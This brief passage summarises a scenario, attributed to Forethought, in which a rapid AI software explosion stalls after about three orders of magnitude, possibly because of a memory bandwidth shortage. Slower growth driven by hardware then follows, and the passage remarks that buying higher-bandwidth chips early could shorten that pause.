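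In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and slower explosions driven by better chips and more factories follow. A shortage of memory bandwidth could cause that slowdown. An AI company that expected the shortage could shorten the gap between the two phases by ordering chips with more bandwidth while its software was still improving quickly.
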